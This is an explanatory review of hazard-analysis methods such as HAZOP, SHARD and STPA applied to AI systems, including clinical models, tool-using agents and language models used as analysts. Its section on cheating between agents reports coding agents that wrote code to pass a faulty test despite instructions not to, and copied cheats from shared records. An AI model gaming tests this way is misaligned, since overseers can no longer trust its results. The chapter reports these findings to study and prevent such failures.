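*The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety* (Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues, 2023) applies HAZOP guide words to the data used to train a model that predicts whether a person with type 2 diabetes is at high risk of developing high blood pressure. A false alarm could lead a doctor to prescribe drugs with harmful side effects, while a missed risk could end in a heart attack or stroke. The researchers preferred HAZOP's guide words to SHARD's because they were interested in the quantity of data, and "more" and "less" are useful prompts for that.

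The table gives some of their findings for body mass index (BMI), the input that most influenced the predictions.

| Guide word | Gap in the training data | Effect on patients | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | An ethnic group with a higher genetic risk is missing | Unreliable predictions for that group | An expert reviews the database; the doctor talks to the patient |
| Part of | Many records lack a BMI | Poor predictions for people with a high or low BMI | Fill gaps by a method that reduces bias; record BMI in future |
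| More | Most patients have a high BMI | Less accurate predictions for people with a low BMI | Choose training examples from the whole range |
| Early | The BMI is out of date by the time of diagnosis | The model underestimates the risk | Use records from close to the diagnosis |

More than half the values were missing for a typical input, so the team had to fill the gaps. Inserting the average is the simplest method, but it makes an unusual patient look ordinary. The team instead used a second learned model to predict each missing value from the rest of the record. But even a good prediction can remove useful information. Their clinical expert pointed out that a value may be missing because another illness kept the patient from attending the clinic.

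The database had over 42,000 rows and 14,000 types of entry, far too many to analyse one by one. The team therefore kept 20 frequently recorded inputs, trained the model and began the hazard analysis with the most influential one. This saves much work, but the analysis should find important information that clinics fail to record, and selecting inputs by frequency could exclude that information before the analysis starts.

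Some of the protections are also hard to apply. Ryan Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that an expert could not effectively review such a large database without some automation. They also suggest showing the doctor similar patients from the training data, but having to disguise those patients' identities might make the examples less useful.

The table contains predictions, and the study does not report error rates for the groups concerned. Developers could test the prediction about low BMI by comparing the model's errors for people with low and high BMI. To test the prediction about a missing ethnic group, they would first need records from that group.

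### What a meeting can find and what needs data

People in a meeting can find a cause when one of them knows how it works. A nurse knows that a busy ward delays doses, and an intensive care doctor knows that a sudden change in dose is dangerous. An engineer can point out that a model has no input for the latest change. They can enter such causes in a SHARD table without any test results.

They are much less able to predict what a model will learn. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained a similar sepsis model repeatedly, varying one design choice at a time: whether the inputs included past treatment, the length of the time steps, the reward, the type of network that summarised the patient's history, and the random seed. The recommendations were sensitive to all five.

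A doctor could have predicted that past treatment matters. But there is no medical reason for a patient's dose to depend on the random numbers used to start training, and nobody in a meeting could say how much it will. Developers can measure this by training the model several times and comparing the doses it recommends for the same patients. For the York model, similar experiments could show which of Jia's five general causes produced most of the sudden changes. The team changed an input and the cost function together, so its results do not show how much each change helped.

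Tests on records can also miss errors because the records are incomplete. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons that the record does not fully capture. A model might associate high doses with death because doctors give them to patients who are already dying. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid loss that no one can measure. A model that lacks this information may recommend more fluid for a patient who is already visibly swollen with it. Repeating the test on the same records would not reveal the problem, but a doctor who treats such patients could.

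In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), Ji, Oberst and colleagues combined the two approaches. They picked out patients for whom a sepsis model recommended surprisingly aggressive treatment or predicted a surprisingly good outcome. Clinicians then compared the simulated course of each patient's illness with what had happened in hospital. They found that the model predicted some patients would go home without first coming off vasopressors, which is clinically implausible. It also tended to recommend high vasopressor doses, possibly because the data contained few examples of them. A SHARD team could review cases in the same way before filling in the "value" rows, so that it had specific errors to explain.

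## Language models as the system studied and as analysts

Engineers analyze the hazards of products that contain language models, which write text in response to text. Some engineers also use language models to carry out part of the analysis.

### What "value" means for free text

The 16-bit speed signal described earlier has 65,535 possible wrong readings at any moment. If a model writes a 100-word reply from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of possible replies is 470 digits long. Many of those replies would be acceptable, so analysts cannot treat every reply but one as wrong, as they can with readings of the speed signal.

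Text can also be wrong in several unrelated ways. If someone asks an assistant whether two medicines are safe to take together, the reply might contain a false statement, leave out a warning, suit an adult but not the child who needs the medicine, or bury the warning in so much detail that the reader misses it. An analyst who writes only "incorrect answer" has not identified any of these hazards. The analyst can do better by first considering what the reader will do with the text, then choosing variants of the guide word "value" to match.

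Users can also invent tasks that the developers never listed. *ARGOS* (2026), which proposes a way to write safety requirements for robots that follow everyday instructions, argues that analysis from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", fails for these robots. This claim is slightly too strong, since an analyst can still ask what happens if the robot lifts something when it should not. But the list does not specify what users will ask the robot to lift, and the severity depends on whether it is a box or a baby.

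### An agent's tool calls

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses its own steps and carries them out with tools, such as a web search or an email account. Tool calls are easier to study than free text because developers define the tools, and each call has a name, contents and a time. A tool call therefore fits SHARD's definition of a service.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves calendar clashes. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. A user adds a private medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, but the email reveals what the appointment is for.

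The table illustrates how SHARD's guide words could apply to this agent. The "value" row describes the leak, and the other deviations are invented.

| Guide word | Deviation | Effect | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The agent moves the meeting but emails nobody | A colleague arrives at the old time | Require an email to every attendee after each change |
| Commission | The agent moves a meeting that clashes with nothing | Needless disruption | Allow changes only to events that overlap |
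| Early | The agent emails the new time before the user agrees to it | Colleagues rearrange their day for a change that may not happen | Hold the email until the user confirms |
| Late | The email arrives after the old starting time | A colleague has already turned up | Alert the user if the email has not gone out in time |
| Value | The email gives the reason for the change | Colleagues learn private medical information | Block private details from emails |

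The difficulty with free text remains, but only in the fields that contain it, such as the body of the email. Analysts also have to trace information between calls. The agent should be able to both read the calendar and email colleagues, and the leak happens because the model puts a detail from the calendar into an email. Doshi and colleagues consider such combinations of calls a greater source of risk than individual calls.

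One study used an adapted form of STPA to list the people an agent affects, what each of them values and how the agent's behaviour could make them lose it. The resulting requirements became rules that a separate program checks before each call. The rules can forbid an action, require it, allow it without asking the user, or make the agent ask first.

To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues modelled the agent in Alloy, a tool that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. This is stronger evidence than a few successful trials, but it depends on correct labels. If nobody marks the appointment as private, the rule will let its title through. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules, and they limit their proposal to agents with a narrow job, because precise safety requirements are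 hard to write for an agent that can do almost anything.

### Misinterpretation, overconfidence and drift

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) adds guide words for AI to HAZOP. Chambers works in the Science Division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE funded the work, but according to a notice in the presentation, it does not necessarily reflect HSE policy and does not change existing guidance.

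The example is a small self-driving vehicle that carries materials around a factory, not a language model. The last column of the table illustrates how the same words could apply to the calendar agent.

| Guide word | Deviation of the factory vehicle | Illustration for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | It takes a reflective floor for open space | It moves the wrong one of two meetings with people called Sam |
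| Overconfidence | It attempts a risky manoeuvre because it is too sure of clearing an obstacle | It cancels a meeting on a guess instead of asking |
| Drift | Its movements become erratic as the factory changes | Its emails start to include more detail after the supplier updates the model |

"Misinterpretation" is a kind of value failure, and analysts still have to work out what the system might misinterpret. "Overconfidence" is more useful because it leads analysts to ask when the system should have stopped or asked for help. "Drift" may be the most valuable addition for language models, because a SHARD table describes a design at one moment, while the supplier may replace the model several times during a product's life.

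Chambers also adapts layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the chance that each safeguard fails. In one example, a navigation error happens once in ten years. The four safeguards have failure probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, so the estimate is one collision in a million years, against a target of one in 100,000 years.

The calculation is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Chambers warns that the vehicle's error detector may fail when the main model does if developers trained both on similar data. If the two always failed together, the vehicle would only just meet the target. Two of the other safeguards, a remote override and an emergency stop button, need an operator to react. If a distracted operator used neither, collisions would be ten times more frequent than the target allows.

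Chambers describes the worksheets as conceptual and does not compare the new guide words with the old ones. The new guide words are reasonable suggestions, but there is no evidence yet that teams find more hazards with them.

### Process-oriented hazard analysis

Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA so that people without safety training could use it on AI systems. The lead author first analyzed three systems with help from people who knew them. A developer and a data scientist described a model that warns of sepsis in premature babies. Two researchers met the lead author every month to discuss a system that sets insulin doses. For a model that generates images for video storyboards, the lead author interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15, including artists and people who help develop such models.

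The three studies produced nine control diagrams. The losses ranged from a baby's death to an artist's loss of creativity, which an ordinary safety analysis would leave out. Many of the unsafe actions were human decisions, such as a developer setting a safety filter at the wrong level. A common cause was that the group building the model had no way to report problems to the separate group that collected the data. An analyst who applied guide words only to the model's inputs and outputs would probably not find this cause.

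The result is a guide called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Four graduate students tried a draft, and their comments helped make it clearer. Rismani and colleagues conclude that PHASE helps analysts consider social harms, trace who can prevent each harm and watch for new hazards as a system changes. They base these conclusions on their own experience of the three studies, and did not measure whether newcomers find more hazards with the guide than without it.

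They also acknowledge that STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback, which makes social influence between agents hard to represent. Such influence mattered a great deal in a later experiment.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. The agents were told not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete. Some still wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the marking.

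In some experiments the agents worked in teams and could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic checker labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. The table applies SHARD to the team, with hindsight, to help judge whether a study of one flow at a time would have predicted what happened.

| Flow | Guide word | What the flow contains | Result |
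|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's code to the checker | Value | Code that cheats | 7% of agents working alone cheated |
| Checker's label to the record | Value | "Accepted" beside a cheat | 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated |
| Record to the next agent | None applies | A cheat, correctly labelled "rejected" | 59 of 172 agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected all but one of the cheats they saw |
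| Instructions to the agent | None applies | A true statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such statement |

A SHARD analyst could easily have suggested the deviations in the first two rows. Looking for causes of a wrong "accepted" label would have led the analyst to the visible tests, and then to the sensible protection of accepting code only after it also passes hidden tests. Vaid recommends the same change.

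The hazards in the next two rows are much harder to find, because the information is correct, arrives on time and goes to the intended recipient. The danger comes from what the agent does after reading it. A language model may treat a record of someone else's rejected work as a set of examples to copy, whereas analysts can usually assume that such a record will not change the rules an ordinary program follows.

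A SHARD analyst could raise this problem only when checking whether the intended behaviour is safe. An STPA analyst would ask when it could be hazardous to show the record, which is closer to the right question. For agents that read each other's work, both methods would benefit from also asking what happens if the agent imitates what it reads.

How cheating spreads is even harder to predict from a table. An analyst who followed the cross-references from code to record, and from the record to the next agent's code, would end up back at the start. The analyst would find a loop, but couldn't tell from it whether cheating grows or dies out. It would grow if, for example, six agents saw each cheat and each had more than a one in six chance of copying it, because each cheat would then lead on average to more than one other.

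Vaid tested this in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

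The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An analyst could have suggested that agents might copy a cheat, but an experiment was needed to show which ones would and how far the cheating would spread.

All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most of the experiments used a single model, so the percentages may not apply to other kinds of work. The experiments still show that analysts can approve each agent separately and miss a serious problem in the team.

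### Drafting a hazard study with a model

A language model can apply a list of prompts to hundreds of items without fatigue. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, argue that this could make hazard analysis practical for ordinary software. With help from GPT-4o, they carried out an STPA of an app that recommends walking trails and listed 20 groups of people, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. The hazard step took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

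The researchers say they would not otherwise have anticipated some of the hazards, such as recommending a trail in an ecologically sensitive area. But after they merged similar entries, only 50 distinct hazards remained. One of these was the lack of a central dashboard, which is a missing safeguard rather than a state that can lead to harm. Producing the list takes less effort than reviewing it, since reading 1,159 entries at one a minute would take more than 19 hours.

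Hong and colleagues wrote a position paper with an example and did not compare the results with an expert analysis. They warn that developers may rely too heavily on the model and that people without safety training may produce a more superficial study.

Early commercial tools had more basic problems. *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* (Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur, 2024) reviewed 18 products for a conference of the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). Sixteen provided templates or libraries of known deviations, and only two used AI. One of these, SALUS HAZOP AI, used a language model to suggest past incidents, questions for the team and entries for the HAZOP table.

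Users found it tedious to type in descriptions of their equipment, and the tool became less accurate when a plant differed from the supplied examples. It also sometimes invented incidents, which is a serious fault because records of real accidents are one of the best ways to correct a team's mistaken beliefs about what can happen. The developer stopped work on the tool. Elhosary and colleagues based their review on demonstrations, trials and discussions with suppliers, so it does not measure how often these problems occurred.

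### How many of the suggestions are valid?

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same plant drawing and compared their worksheets with one written by experts. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the expert worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid. A worksheet can therefore resemble an expert's in wording and format even when most of its scenarios are invalid.

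Gemini suggested the most scenarios, averaging 34 per worksheet. At the rates above, 6 to 13 of them would be valid. The safeguards were mostly procedures for people to follow, which usually protect less well than changes to the equipment. The models studied, which included GPT-4o, are now old.

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer language models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses that certified engineers had written for car projects. All the cases involved a car producing drive force when it should not, in different traffic and weather. The models had to describe the resulting danger and then rate its risk under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard.

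The language models were very good at naming who might get hurt, with most scores close to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored only about 0.2 on explaining how the danger would arise in the particular situation, often because they left out an important part of the situation. The best score for assigning the risk class was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that weights every class equally.

When asked to write out their reasoning first, the models wrongly decided that 41.0% of the cases in the standard's classes A to C needed no special safety measures, compared with 14.9% when they were not asked to. For class C, the highest in the data, the figure rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Yet one model's overall accuracy rose from 24% to 53%, probably in part because many of the cases really did need no special measures. A company that looked only at accuracy could therefore choose the method that dismissed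 more of the real risks.

Wu and colleagues supplied the same deviation in every case, so these results cover tracing a deviation's effects but not finding deviations. The engineers' ratings are also imperfect, since two reviewers agreed on about 90% of them and a senior engineer settled the rest.

Models also have trouble keeping a long analysis coherent. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT and Gemini to carry out STPA and FRAM on their own. Both quickly produced plenty of information but failed to follow up on their earlier outputs. This defeats much of the purpose of STPA, in which each unsafe command must trace back to a hazard and a loss.

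### Making it impossible to skip a prompt

Ordinary software can enforce some of the structure that language models tend to lose. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command. The language model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. With four types of unsafe command, a control system with 5 controllers and 4 commands each would have 80 slots, and a reviewer could check that none was blank.

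This is a good division of work, but the model still produces the list of controllers. If it leaves one out, the tool creates no slots for that controller's commands. A model can also fill a slot with a plausible but wrong answer. Engineers therefore still have to judge the contents of a study that the tool has made complete in form.

Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself. They found that someone could tamper with the description of a system to steer the analysis, or email a report before anyone had resolved its errors. The tool therefore blocks users from emailing a report with unresolved errors unless an engineer records a reason for the override. It also records which model and instructions produced each analysis. These protections are worth having in any tool whose output engineers may use to decide that a design is safe.

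### Wider lists and narrower searches

Language models can suggest additional deviations. They may be especially useful for hazards that are on record but unknown to the team, like the earlier ammonium nitrate explosions that the Toulouse factory's safety reports did not cover. Someone would have to check each accident the model cites against the original record, in case the model invented it.

Engineers may search less carefully for hazards once they have a model's draft. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes four ways this could happen. The draft can lead engineers to think only in its categories. They may spend their time checking its entries instead of looking for missing ones. They may doubt a hazard they have found because the model did not mention it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the study.

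As an invented example, suppose a design has 100 hazards, engineers working alone would find 70, and a model's draft contains 50. If the engineers searched as well as before, they would find 70% of the 50 hazards the draft missed, for a total of 85. But if each of Siddique's four effects reduced their success by a fifth, they would find only about 14 of those 50. The total would be 64, fewer than the 70 they would find without the draft. In this example, the draft helps only if the engineers find more than 20 of the hazards it missed.

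Siddique's argument is theoretical, and the figures for how engineers divide their time are estimates. Better evidence that AI can make skilled people perform worse comes from a field experiment with 758 consultants, which Siddique cites. AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities, but those tasks were consulting work, not hazard analysis. A direct test would give teams the same design and the same number of hours, some with a model and some without, and count the valid hazards each team found.

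Until someone does that, the order of work is the easiest thing to change. Siddique suggests that engineers complete their own analysis first and then ask the model to look for gaps, so that its draft doesn't limit their search. It also makes sense to let the model add entries but not remove them, because the models in the car study dismissed many real risks. If the team rejects a hazard the model proposes, an engineer should record the reason, as in an ordinary HAZOP.
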